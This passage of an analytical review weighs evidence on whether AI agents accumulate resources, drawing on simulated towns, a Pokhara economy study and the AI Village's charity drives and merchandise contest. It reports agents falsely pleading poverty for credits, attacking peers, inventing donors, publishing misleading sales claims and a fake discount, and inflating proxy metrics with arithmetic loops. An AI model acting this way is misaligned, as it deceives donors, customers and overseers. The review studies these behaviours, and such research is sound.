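The false pleas are better evidence of accumulation. Agents told one peer after another that they had no credits and would shut down without a gift, while the ledger showed that they had credits to spend. The totals overstate how common this was, because the researchers counted a plea to five peers as five pleas. One Grok agent, also called Mira, held about 15 credits while she begged for one more, and she never spent any on recharging even though she was running out of energy. An agent gathering credits to survive would have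 recharged first, so her behaviour is hard to explain as instrumental. She may have wanted credits for their own sake, but she may equally have failed to connect the balance in her prompt with her need for energy.

The GPT-5-mini agents showed too little interest in resources. According to Huxiu, they kept discussing plans for cooperation and all starved within seven days. Their prompt included a warning that they would die and an explanation of how to prevent it. If every capable language model had a drive to acquire resources, it would likely have appeared here.

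Every town began with a Gini coefficient of zero, so wealth did become unequal. By the standard formula, the mixed town's coefficient of 0.59 among three survivors would mean that one of them held roughly 90% of the credits. Hoarding was among the town's banned acts, but Akkil and colleagues had no reliable way to detect it. Their classifier, a language model that checked batches of 50 actions for violations, found no hoarding in any town, which they attribute to the limited context it saw. They present one representative run per town and do not claim to rank the models.

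### A town where money stopped moving

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents could work shifts, buy food, pay each other and, if they owned a business, set its prices and wages. The software recorded every rupee. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used the model Qwen3.8-27B, and one lasted 26 weeks.

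In one experiment, researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. Almost two weeks later, the recipients were still ahead of the other agents by 96.7% of that amount. They had spent only about 200 rupees more than agents who received nothing, or 4% of the grant, and that difference could have been due to chance. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

These agents kept money they had no evident plan to use, but they had done nothing to get it. Business owners were similarly passive. When the researchers raised the rate at which tourists arrived from 0.5 to 6 an hour, business revenue rose 4.6-fold and wages hardly moved, so the businesses kept the gains. An owner intent on getting rich might have tried charging more, yet agents changed only about 0.3% of menu prices. They used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls.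 The money piled up because agents left it alone, which is the difference between having and pursuing that Gallow's billionaire illustrates.

The longer runs show no sign that wealth was becoming concentrated in a few agents. The correlation between agents' wealth rankings at the start and the end, where 1 means no change in order, was 0.964 after two weeks and 0.752 after 26 weeks. Over those 26 weeks, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to 0.643, although this was a single run.

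Replacing Qwen with another model, gpt-oss-20b, lowered median wealth by 23% and increased inequality. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on either, though the comparison included only six matched pairs of runs. An agent keeps its bank balance even if it forgets how it got the money, whereas acquaintances in Smallville were of little use to an agent that couldn't remember them.

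Regmi and colleagues describe the agents' tools but do not print the prompt, so it is unclear whether the prompt encouraged saving. They also did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would get money circulating again.

### The objection that agents imitate game players

Language models are trained on many game guides, player forums and stories about survival. A prompt that lists energy points and an attack command may lead a model to continue in the style of that material, in which players stockpile supplies and kill rivals because the game rewards it. The agent's behaviour would then reflect how people play survival games, and would be weak evidence of what the same model would do with a company's bank account.

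The objection applies most directly to Project Sid, whose agents were in a commercial game and had a prompt that called them players. Emergence World has many of the same features. Its agents have needs on a scale from 0 to 100, much like characters in The Sims, and the description of the arson tool tells an agent to use it only if "your character" is driven to destruction, revenge or chaos. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* presents the platform as the latest step in a history that includes the computer games Theme Park and Republic: The Revolution. The Pokhara town has fewer such cues, and its agents behaved less dramatically.

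When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling GPT-4o that it was playing a game, its attacks fell from 83% to 17%. They use this result to answer the objection that the model attacked because it already thought it was playing, in which case the sentence should have left the attacks unchanged or made them more frequent. They suggest that the original attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct. In preliminary tests, they also saw similar behaviour after replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording.

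This test is reasonable but inconclusive. With six trials per condition, a gap of that size would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results table shows attacks only without the sentence, while the paper's text describes the reverse. The default prompt already read like the rules of a game, so the extra sentence may have changed what sort of player the model imitated. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to survival reasoning that models absorb from human writing, which is also a kind of imitation. They leave open whether the agents form real goals or only match patterns.

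Emergence AI's researchers instead attribute the crime in their towns to the ample time agents had to develop distinct traits and behaviours, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. That cannot be the main reason in the Grok town, where agents were punching each other within hours of the start and five had committed offences by the end of the first day. The Claude agents are better evidence that the setting didn't dictate the behaviour, because all the towns had the same prompts and tools and the Claude agents committed no crimes. However, models may also differ in how readily they play a villain.

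Small changes in wording affect agents' behaviour even when the wording doesn't mention games. In the GovSim study of expulsion, proposals to remove a member passed nearly seven times as often when they deferred the removal as when they named the member. If agents had a fixed drive to protect their share of a resource, phrasing should matter less. If they respond to how a situation is presented, they may also behave differently when the accounts are real and the people they deal with can complain, which none of these simulations could test.

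## How the AI Village runs: computers, memory and changing goals

The AI Village's agents use real email accounts and real websites, and the people they write to can complain. In Emergence World, an agent that stopped recharging died, but Sage pays for its agents' computing whether or not they bring in any money. Village agents therefore don't face the threat of death that made hoarding hard to interpret in the simulated towns. Binksmith put the computing cost at about $10,000 a month in June 2026, when more than 15 agents ran for four hours every weekday, or less than $8 per agent per hour. What the agents can gather and keep depends mostly on their scaffold and on the rules that Sage's staff set, and staff have changed both several times.

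### One turn of the loop

Each agent has its own Linux computer and may install any software on it. The computer is a virtual machine that Sage rented from the hosting company DigitalOcean, according to *The AI Village*, a mid-2025 interview with Binksmith on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Staff wrote the first part of the agent's prompt, which describes its situation and tools and repeats the current goal. The agent's memory comes next, followed by recent chat messages and the agent's latest actions, along with its thoughts while taking them. If the agent wants to answer an email, the model's first tool call might be a click on the browser icon. The next prompt includes a screenshot of the open browser, and the model might then click on the inbox.

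Opening the message, typing an answer and sending it might take ten turns, or many more if the clicks miss. In 2025 the Claude models were good at judging coordinates but most others were not, so staff gave the others a function that takes a description of a button and returns its position. Gemini agents get a standing reminder to use it before every click. Agents can also type commands and receive the output as text. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it works only this way and sometimes asks other agents to do tasks that need a mouse.

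An agent learns about its computer only through these prompts, and it can misread them. In May 2026, a temporary agent opened the Village's public website, which streams the agents' screens live. According to its memory file, which AI Digest publishes, it mistook its own screen for that of another agent stuck in a loop and asked the others to check on that agent.

Sending a chat message is a tool call too. In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for the chat tool among the programs on its computer, didn't find it and concluded that it had lost the tool. Another agent, Claude Fable 5, corrected it, according to AI Digest's summary of the goal that ran from July to November. Language models write these summaries, and they carry a warning that they might be inaccurate.

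### What every agent starts with

Staff normally give a newcomer these resources, as well as its computer and a place in the group chat:

- A Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail and lets the agent sign in to many other websites.
- An account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and membership of the Village's GitHub organisation, where the agents keep their projects.
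- Use of that organisation's token for the hosting company Cloudflare, which lets the agents publish websites with databases.

Signing up for Twitter goes beyond this kit, but it is only a small step, because the Google account does much of the work.

Staff gave the agents Google accounts but in 2025 withheld the passwords, because agents would have leaked them on the live stream. An agent that was logged out had to ask for help. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that some agents got creative, posting repeatedly in the chat and getting other agents to email the help desk for them. The agents could do little of their assigned work without access to their accounts.

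The agents were not normally given money. When they spent about two weeks in 2025 looking for an event venue, they had no budget, but they hallucinated one of $2,000 and ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets.

The temporary agent of May 2026 ran on a model that other Village agents had fine-tuned to serve as their leader. On its first day, it noted that it did not yet have the usual Google and GitHub accounts and that staff would set them up over the weekend. It could still direct work through the chat, and it spent the rest of the day assigning parts of a small software package to its colleagues.

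### Notes, rewrites and searches

At each consolidation, the scaffold appends the agent's new entry to its existing notes, and the next session starts with the full notes in the prompt. A Village agent therefore sees all of its notes at every turn, but they contain only what it wrote down. Agents in Smallville kept every memory and used a formula to select a few.

The notes eventually exceed a maximum length. The scaffold then prompts the agent to rewrite them, and the new version replaces the old one entirely. Staff encourage agents to keep as much information as they can and want to. The scaffold also rejects rewrites that are too short, so that an agent doesn't carelessly delete most of its notes at once.

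The agents worked out the minimum length on 25 May 2026, when staff gave them a single day to improve their memories. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its notes from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, but the scaffold rejected anything below 7,500. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier been allowed 6,486 because it was making an ordinary addition. The temporary agent's memory file confirms the figure. While rewriting its notes four days later, the agent reminded itself to produce at least 7,500 characters.

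The memory system was looser in 2025. An agent could add a line to its notes after each chat message or computer session, and the same model compressed the notes when they grew too long.

An agent that has forgotten something can also search the Village's history. It asks a question about a range of dates, and another model reads the full chat transcript for that period and answers. But the agent has to suspect there is something to look for. Kozobarich finds that even with this tool the agents make poor use of the record, and that they write documents of lessons learned and later rediscover the same lessons.

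### How an agent loses something it still has

An agent that stops noting its Twitter account, as Binksmith describes, can in practice lose it. The account and its followers still exist, and the agent may still be able to sign in, but it has no reason to try unless something in its prompt mentions the account. A colleague might bring it up, or the agent might come across it in one of its old projects.

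The surviving notes suggest that agents take some care over this. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* reproduces the agent's memory from 4 December 2026, which opens with its name, email address and chat room, followed by the Village's hours and the current goal. The notes in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, from the same day, begin with an email address and the agents' shared space on GitLab. Claude Opus 4 left the Village in September 2025, but AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* shows that it still has a memory file listing its email address and the help desk. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a retired agent can return with its memory intact, so Opus 4 would still have these details if it came back.

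These lists are weak evidence of what the agents want. Staff ask agents to keep as much as they can, so an agent that keeps an account on its list from one rewrite to the next may only be following instructions. Forgetting an account is more informative, because an agent strongly attached to its audience would presumably write the audience down. But the agent may also have left the account out because it misjudged what it would need.

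Notes can also change meaning as they are carried forward. During the 2026 charity drive, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on an outside social network were mostly talking to themselves, and it listed the threads to avoid. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that when Gemini compressed its memory, it turned this sensible note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Kozobarich describes a less obvious version of the problem, in which an agent keeps a note that it checked something but loses the doubts it had when checking, so it treats the matter as settled in the next session. An agent could come to believe in this way that it has a contact or supporter it never had.

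### How short sessions add up to months

AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the agent was active for 1,493 hours over 303 days, with 4,983 computer sessions and 143,321 actions on its computer. Sessions therefore averaged about 29 actions. If the agent had consolidated every 40 actions throughout, it would have started afresh about 3,600 times. GPT-5.6 Sol worked more slowly, at 73 actions an hour, so 40 actions took it about half an hour.

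Each stretch of work is short, but an agent can begin where the last one stopped. It reads its goal and notes, takes the next step, and records what it did and what should follow. In 2025, staff announced each of the first two goals once in the chat. The prompt did not repeat them, but the agents still kept to each for about 30 days. The prompt now includes a reminder, so agents no longer rely on memory alone to keep to an assigned goal.

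Agents can miss events between sessions because the Village keeps running while they consolidate. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5* reproduces a note from November 2026 in which the agent reminds itself to reread the last ten or so chat events before claiming a task, because it had twice been given a go-ahead while consolidating. In September, GLM-5.2 consolidated early, missed everything in a joint session with other agents, and filed notes that it said it had reconstructed.

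Agents don't always follow the rules they write down. Claude Opus 4.7's notes told it to look for its own recent messages before posting, but it still sent a colleague the same feedback twice. During the day spent on memory, it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". In response, GPT-5.5 wrote a script to block duplicate messages, and other agents built similar checks.

On the same day, many of the agents got around the limit on memory by reducing their notes to a short guide and moving the detail into files on GitHub, where there was far more room. An agent that does this well can keep track of many more accounts and contacts than its prompt could hold. But it has to remember to open the files, and the agents spent the day building the archives rather than using them.

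Claude Opus 5 spent months trying to disprove mathematical conjectures, longer than it could remember, and relied on such records to help it avoid counting the same result twice. In October 2026 it reported that a duplicate check had saved it for the 46th time, after two conjectures at the top of its queue turned out to be ones it had already disproved.

### More agents, longer days and new goals

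At first Sage kept the Village at four agents by removing one whenever it added another. It stopped in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 joined on the same day. Sage now adds leading companies' frontier models as they come out and seldom removes an agent. Grok 4 left because it couldn't use the tools, and o3 because it had spread hallucinated information for months.

The figures below come from AI Digest's timeline for 2025, and from Tekofsky, Binksmith and Kozobarich.

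| Date | Agents | Hours each weekday |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 July 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| 18 August 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| 22 October 2025 | 8 | 4 |
| End of 2025 | 11 | 4 |
| June 2026 | More than 15 | 4 |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 |

The Village went from 8 agent-hours a day to 216, or 27 times as many. This increase alone may explain higher numbers of accounts or followers in 2026, so comparisons with 2025 should allow for the hours worked. The Village has probably kept growing, since GPT-5.6 Sol's profile in December 2026 compares 38 agents, although some of those may have left. The monthly cost has probably risen too. AI Village, the project's newsletter, gives the new hours as 9am to 5pm Pacific time but repeats June's figures of $10,000 a month and 20 hours a week.

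In May and June 2026, staff usually divided the agents between two chat rooms. One held the most capable model from each leading company and the best open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download. The other agents shared the second room. This let staff watch the strongest models without interruptions from weaker ones, and limited which colleagues an agent could easily influence. In July staff put the agents together in one general room, according to AI Digest. GPT-5.6 Sol was still there in December, according to its notes.

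The goals changed too. The first two, one for charity and one for a live event, lasted about five weeks each. From August 2025 most lasted a week or two, and in several weeks the agents could do whatever they liked. On 6 July 2026, staff gave each of 22 agents its own goal, and these ran for four months. The agents then shared a project again, a census of the world's AI agents, and spent the start of December on the goal "Maximize your own joy".

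Agents keep their memory each time the goal changes. When one goal ended in May 2026, staff suggested that agents note that it was finished, but did not clear the old notes. An agent's notes can therefore still list an account it opened for a shop when it is playing in a chess tournament.

Human viewers played a large part in the Village's early months, when anyone watching could write in the group chat. Viewers rescued the agents, sent them on errands or tried to trick them. Claude Opus 4 kept a list in its memory of which visitors were helpful and which it should not trust. Staff later closed the chat to viewers so that any strategy would be the agents' own. Binksmith says viewers could write until August 2025, while Tekofsky dates the change to the middle of a merchandise competition that ended in mid-July. Human advice may therefore have influenced anything the agents gathered between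 those dates, and people could still email them afterwards.

Researchers can check some of this against AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains about 165,000 memory entries, 1.14 million computer turns (most with screenshots), and a dated log of changes to the prompts, tools and memory system. Its documentation advises treating an agent's account of its work as a claim and checking it against the screenshots. It also advises caution with the model-written summaries, because the models that wrote them could not see inside the computer sessions.

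### Staff messages and outreach approval

Staff try to leave the agents alone. In June 2026, they typically sent a message to start each goal and one to four more during the week. They step in when the scaffold breaks, when an agent is understandably confused about its surroundings, and sometimes when the agents drift far from the goal. In June, some agents ran millions of arithmetic loops to raise their score for "impressiveness", a proxy metric that could go up without any impressive result. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), they stopped after a staff member intervened. In August, staff asked every agent to check whether its work still served its goal, and several admitted that some of it did not.

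The scaffold has also pushed agents to keep busy. Idleness was a problem from the first week, when GPT-4o paused itself for 12 hours (Binksmith, *Introducing the AI Village*). Sage later added an automatic nudge for idle agents. By August 2026 it was prompting agents that were deliberately waiting, and staff switched it off. In October they removed the tool that let agents pause. An agent that keeps producing pages or opening accounts after it has done what the goal requires may therefore be responding to a system that discouraged it from stopping, rather than to a drive to accumulate.

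Staff restrict the agents' contact with people more than any other activity. Before writing to a person or posting on a website meant for humans, an agent must submit the recipient and the text to staff for approval. Staff approve the message only if they expect it to substantially benefit the recipient. They introduced the rule because agents tended to overestimate or ignore that benefit, most visibly in a run of unsolicited emails in 2025. Agents don't need approval to answer someone who wrote to them first or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

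Staff do refuse some requests. In November 2026 they took less than three minutes to approve an email telling a researcher about duplicated rows in a table of results. A few days later they refused an email to another researcher and advised the agent to write only about larger issues, and much less often. Staff refuse by sending a prompt that tells the agent not to go ahead. Some emails to researchers were also quarantined in July 2026, so the agents' obedience may not have been the only thing stopping emails.

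The rule makes a short list of human contacts hard to interpret, because the agent may have wanted a longer one. Its requests, including those that staff refused, are a better guide to what it was seeking. An agent that contacted people after a refusal would be breaking the rule to do so, which is stronger evidence of a drive than a long list of approved contacts. Contacts with outside AI agents are easier to interpret because they don't need approval.

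### A second Opus 4.5 in another scaffold

A poor scaffold could make agents look uninterested in resources when they were only unable to get them. Sage partly tested for this by adding a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)*, this agent arrived on 26 January 2026 and typed commands where the first Opus 4.5 clicked buttons. Over four months, staff noticed no major difference in competence between the two. Binksmith concludes that the Village scaffold probably does not hold the models back much compared with the best general-purpose alternatives.

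This is only an impression. Each version had its own memory, so differences between their histories could have hidden a difference between the scaffolds. The Claude Code version averaged 32 computer actions an hour, against 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the ordinary scaffold, but these rates don't show which scaffold worked better, because one typed command can do the work of many clicks. Binksmith also accepts that a scaffold built for one kind of task can do much better at it, as software made for playing Pokémon has shown. An agent with tools designed for trading or advertising might accumulate much more than any agent in the Village.

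Other agents could also hold an agent back. Sage has run a few experiments in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone, and Tekofsky reports that the lone agent was typically about as effective as the whole group.

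## Money raised and earned: charity drives and merchandise stores

Money is the easiest resource to count, because donation pages and shop accounts keep totals that don't depend on what an agent remembers. Sage made a charity drive the Village's first goal in April 2025. It then ran a contest between merchandise stores that summer and an anniversary charity drive in April 2026.

### The first charity drive

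The four agents began by choosing a charity. Binksmith reports that they searched the web and wrote Google Docs, and that o1 made a comparison spreadsheet. GPT-4o leaned towards the World Wildlife Fund, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, a profile written by another model. AI Digest's *o1*, a similar profile, describes o1 working through the top charities of GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good a donation does. It put the cost of saving a life through Helen Keller International's vitamin A programme at about $3,500, and the group chose Helen Keller International.

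Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work that followed. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, it set up the first donation page, on the fundraising site JustGiving, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried and failed to do the same. It also opened a Twitter account, held a question-and-answer session, sent a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who want their donations to do the most good. The JustGiving page raised $300 in the first week. Claude Sonnet explains in *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* that cross-border restrictions prevented some supporters in the European Union from giving, so the agents opened a second page for another charity. They set a target of $3,500 for each.

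The other agents contributed less. o1 spent six days trying to email a press release and kept typing the subject line into the recipient field. When a staff member asked about its "major donors", o1 invented three philanthropists and a family foundation, then said it couldn't confirm their names. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you email to donors without considering whether it could send one, then made up an email address. A human had to point out that the address wasn't real. The Claude models also refused to tick boxes saying "I am not a robot", which kept them off some websites that might have helped the drive.

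Viewers in the chat both helped and distracted the agents. One suggested a profile picture for the Twitter account, and another offered to match donations at 200%, up to $60. Others wanted a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, a video game or maths lessons in Spanish, and one got the agents to attempt an OnlyFans page. The agents also spent so much time on progress trackers and reports that staff had to urge them to do something else.

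o1's notes put the total at $400 when it left in mid-April. On 9 May, the last day, the agents posted a final appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, which gave the total as $1,984. Helen Keller International had received $1,481 and Malaria Consortium $503. Together this was 28% of the $7,000 target.

### The yield per hour

Tekofsky counts 30 days at about two hours a day, or 60 hours, so the drive raised about $33 an hour while the Village ran. AI Digest's timeline gives 66 hours, which lowers the figure to $30. Four agents worked at once, so the drive raised about $8 an hour per agent.

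These figures overstate how well the agents did. Sage was paying about $3,700 a month for the models and infrastructure, so the drive cost more than twice what it raised. The hourly rate also leaves out the time staff and viewers spent helping. Most donors had come to watch AI agents try to raise money, so some may have donated for the entertainment. The same agents might have raised much less with the same appeals if they had worked without an audience.

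### The anniversary drive

In April 2026, Sage gave the agents the same goal again, with newer models and a similar number of hours. This time they chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that emergency medical care in conflict zones was among the highest-impact uses of donations. The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* by claude.opus.46.model, had a target of $5,000.

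The agents produced far more than in 2025. According to AI Digest's model-written summary, they built a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a trivia game and a memory game about medical supplies. They also wrote guides to getting employers to match donations, and a poem that would unlock when the total reached $500. Not all of the Village's agents took part. Those in the second chat room spent at least the later part of the drive playing a role-playing game.

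The drive closed in late April with $510 from 17 donors. The table compares it with the first drive, using the supporter counts in the agents' final appeal of 2025. Anyone who gave to both charities that year counts twice.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Share of the agents' target | 28% | 10% |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average per supporter | $76 | $30 |
| Viewers in the group chat | Yes | No |

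Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to the audience. Viewers were the main source of donations in 2025, and fewer people followed the second drive. Viewers could no longer chat with the agents, and an AI-run fundraiser was less novel now that many people used agents at work.

This explanation is plausible, but a smaller audience would mainly reduce the number of donors, which fell by only about a third. The average gift fell by about 60%, which accounts for more of the drop in the total. Perhaps people give less when the novelty has worn off or when they can't talk to the agents they are supporting. But with so few donors, one or two generous viewers in 2025 could explain much of the drop. Sage ran each drive once and changed several things in between, so the totals are weak evidence of whether newer models are better or worse at raising money.

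The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Tekofsky suggests this was a habit from the previous week, when they had been meeting agents outside the Village. The rule on outreach approval was another reason. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, posted on the programmers' site DEV, Gemini 3.1 Pro explained that the team had asked staff for permission to post on Reddit, GitHub and the Effective Altruism Forum. While they waited, they kept posting where they already had permission, which included several agent-only sites. A bug in the new approval tool had also lost the first day's requests.

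AI readers seldom have money to give, so the agents asked them to tell their humans to donate. This may have worked at least once. One message on the donation page comes from another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and "his principal Evan", who had come across the Village through its earlier work with outside agents. But posting took much more effort than the results justified. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*, that agent published six essays during the drive, then another admitting that donations hadn't moved in seven hours. The number of essays, a proxy metric, rose without bringing in any money.

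The agents also missed opportunities. GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't create a YouTube channel until a supporter called Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also pointed out that the campaign's thank-you letters were misleading, because a generator had written them, not the agents personally. So people were still helping the agents in 2026, though much less than when anyone could write in the chat.

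### The mistaken record of $232

For the first part of the 2026 drive, the agents believed that the previous year's total was $232, which they had found on another agent's page. By the morning of Friday 10 April they had raised $205. In *AI Agents Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, gemini-3-1-pro asked for the $27 needed to match that total by 2 p.m.

A sixth donor took the total to $235, and the agents celebrated. In *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, gemini-3-1-pro announced the record and asked for a seventh donor. In a second post, *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, it invited readers to see how high the total could go.

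The drive continued past that Friday, and on 14 April a staff member told the agents that the real record was $1,984. gemini-3-1-pro published a correction in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* and set a new target of $2,000. The agents had about $300 at the time and raised another $210 before the drive closed, so the higher target did not obviously speed up donations.

The assigned goal was to raise as much as possible, and the agents had added the milestone of beating the record themselves. Asking for a seventh donor after reaching $235, which was enough to beat the record, was therefore part of the job. It is little evidence of whether they would stop at a limit set by staff. To test that, Sage would have to ask for a fixed sum and leave the agents free to continue after raising it.

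The agents' behavior as the drives ended is more informative. After the 2025 drive, they wrote a final report, stopped asking for donations, and began planning a project to reach a million people. In the last days of the 2026 drive, GPT-5.4 changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of campaign pages. If the agents had valued raising money for its own sake, they might have tried to keep the campaigns going.

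### The merchandise contest

On 26 June 2025, staff told Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to each open a merchandise store, and said the agent with the most profit would win. The agents could start without capital because services such as Printful print a shirt only after someone orders it. The contest lasted 20 days, during which the Village ran for 31 hours.

Staff took the final results from the agents' Printful accounts and announced them in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

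| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 |

The four stores together made $255, or about $8 for each hour the Village ran, compared with at least $30 an hour in the first charity drive. The average order brought in about $22, of which the store kept less than $6. Some customers were again viewers. Extra-small was the only size available, so one of them, RadicalWasp, bought a shirt that did not fit.

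The agents had a poor idea of how much they had sold. o3 thought it had no orders, and Opus thought it had far more than 24. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a model-written account, credits Opus with 40 orders and reports that Gemini never listed a product, but the Printful accounts contradict both claims. Gemini was surprised to learn that it had sold anything. Staff suspected that o3 and Gemini hadn't looked at their orders page lately. If so, they may not have cared much about money.

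Early in the contest, viewers flooded the chat with invented market news, such as a surge in squirrel merchandise and a presidential subsidy for Japanese bears. This led Gemini to replace its own design with a bear T-shirt. Staff then closed the chat to viewers.

Opus won largely by publishing more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site that lets anyone post without verifying an email address. Some were misleading. One announced nine orders in an hour, and several promoted a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. o3 went through Opus's checkout, found no discount and reported this in its own article. Opus may have been willing to deceive customers for a sale, but it was also misreading its own sales figures at the time, so it may have believed some of what it wrote.

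The rivals mostly helped each other. They exchanged fixes for technical problems, wrote troubleshooting guides and kept shared folders. Only one of them could win, which gave them a reason to keep this information to themselves, so their sharing is evidence that they were not pursuing profit alone. They may also have shared out of habit, since all their earlier goals had been joint ones and it takes little effort to pass on a tip about a button that doesn't work. o3 was the most competitive. Besides exposing Opus's discount, it tried to place an order at its own store on the last day, but could not load any payment details before the deadline.

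When the contest ended, staff told the agents that they could do as they pleased with their stores. The agents spent much of the two-day holiday before their next goal working on the stores. Viewers had complained about missing sizes, which the agents struggled to add. o3 also looked for sales statistics and started writing a program to record where its visitors came from. The agents kept working on a resource after the goal had ended, but only briefly, partly in response to complaints, and while they had no other assignment.

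### Who held the money

Successful charity appeals raised the total on the donation page, but the agents never held any of the money. Donations went to the charities through JustGiving or Every.org, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly wrote in its appeals that the agents did not touch the funds.

The agents came closer to owning the store profits, but had little control over those either. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalls in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that staff let the agents use a staff member's details for human verification, so any payout would presumably have gone through a person. The agents had no advertising budget, and a Google Ads campaign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet thought it had set up never launched. Gemini's only suggestion for its $22 was to donate it to a project to make open-source browsers more stable, probably as a joke, since it had spent much of the contest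 blaming its browser for its own misclicks.

In the Village's first week, Binksmith raised the possibility of giving agents access to money, perhaps when they completed bounties set by viewers. The agents sometimes acted as though they already had it. AI Digest's timeline lists "imaginary credit cards" among their distractions during a holiday in May 2025.

None of the accounts from Tekofsky, Binksmith or AI Digest describes an agent seeking funds for itself during the drives or the contest. In Kokotajlo's story, the agents raise money to buy more computing, but the real agents asked for donations to charity and customers for their shops. This is only modest evidence that they didn't want money for themselves, because Sage paid for their computing regardless and they had no practical way to spend cash. A short summary of weeks of activity could also leave out a passing request. A better test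 would use a currency that agents can hold and use themselves, such as mana, the play money of the prediction-market site Manifold, which some Village agents later had.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with its own balance in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the prompt, which instructed the agent to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a preliminary test of how well an AI can manage and acquire economic resources, and reports that it lost money. The agent passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, gave discounts to customers who pressed for them, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, found that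 newer models, better tools and compulsory price checks had largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, still approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice, which could also explain why the Village's rival shopkeepers kept helping each other. The office shop's success did not carry over everywhere. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent running another of these shops into giving away its entire stock, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a later Andon Labs shop as losing money fast.

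## Accounts, access and contacts with people

Village agents never held the money they raised, but after a goal ends they can still sign in to their own accounts and write to people they have met. Accounts and contacts are therefore a better test of accumulation than donations, though a simple count would include access merely left over from old projects.

### The accounts agents opened themselves

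By their second goal, to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people, the agents had opened accounts with the design site Canva and the document-sharing site Etherpad, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. They already had accounts from staff and others that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had opened for the charity drive. They added Printful for the merchandise contest, and Substack and YouTube for later goals. Opening accounts was an ordinary part of their work because each one helped with their goal at the time.

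The agents came closer to acquiring resources in advance when they wanted to phone a library about a room for the event. They couldn't speak, so they asked for human help. A viewer offered to make the call, then pointed out that the agents could book online. But they still wanted to call other venues and weren't sure anyone would help next time, so they tried to open accounts with Zoom, TextNow, Google Voice and Twilio. This is close to what Omohundro's argument predicts, because they were trying to secure a means of action before they needed it. However, they wanted the accounts for the event and had a sensible reason not to rely on volunteers.

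Gemini 2.5 Pro kept trying to get into TextNow after staff told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a park, which left nobody to call. AI Digest could not explain why. This is a small case of excess, because Gemini was spending working time on a phone line the goal no longer called for. It probably doesn't mean that Gemini valued phone access for its own sake, since it was prone to repeating a step without checking whether the step still made sense. During the same goal, it sent more than 40 messages in a row announcing that it was about to stop using its computer, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025).

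### Bans, tests and lost logins

Much of the internet blocks bots, and the agents also locked themselves out. The table lists some of the failures that Tekofsky and AI Digest report.

| Date | Agent | Account | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o1 | Reddit | Reddit suspended it for being a bot |
| May or June 2025 | o3 | Partiful, a site for event invitations | Partiful required a check by text message |
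| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Twitter | Twitter suspended it after Gemini posted its own password |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and others | Reddit | Reddit's security filter blocked them |
| October 2025 | The group | Static.app, a hosting site | Static.app suspended the new account at once |
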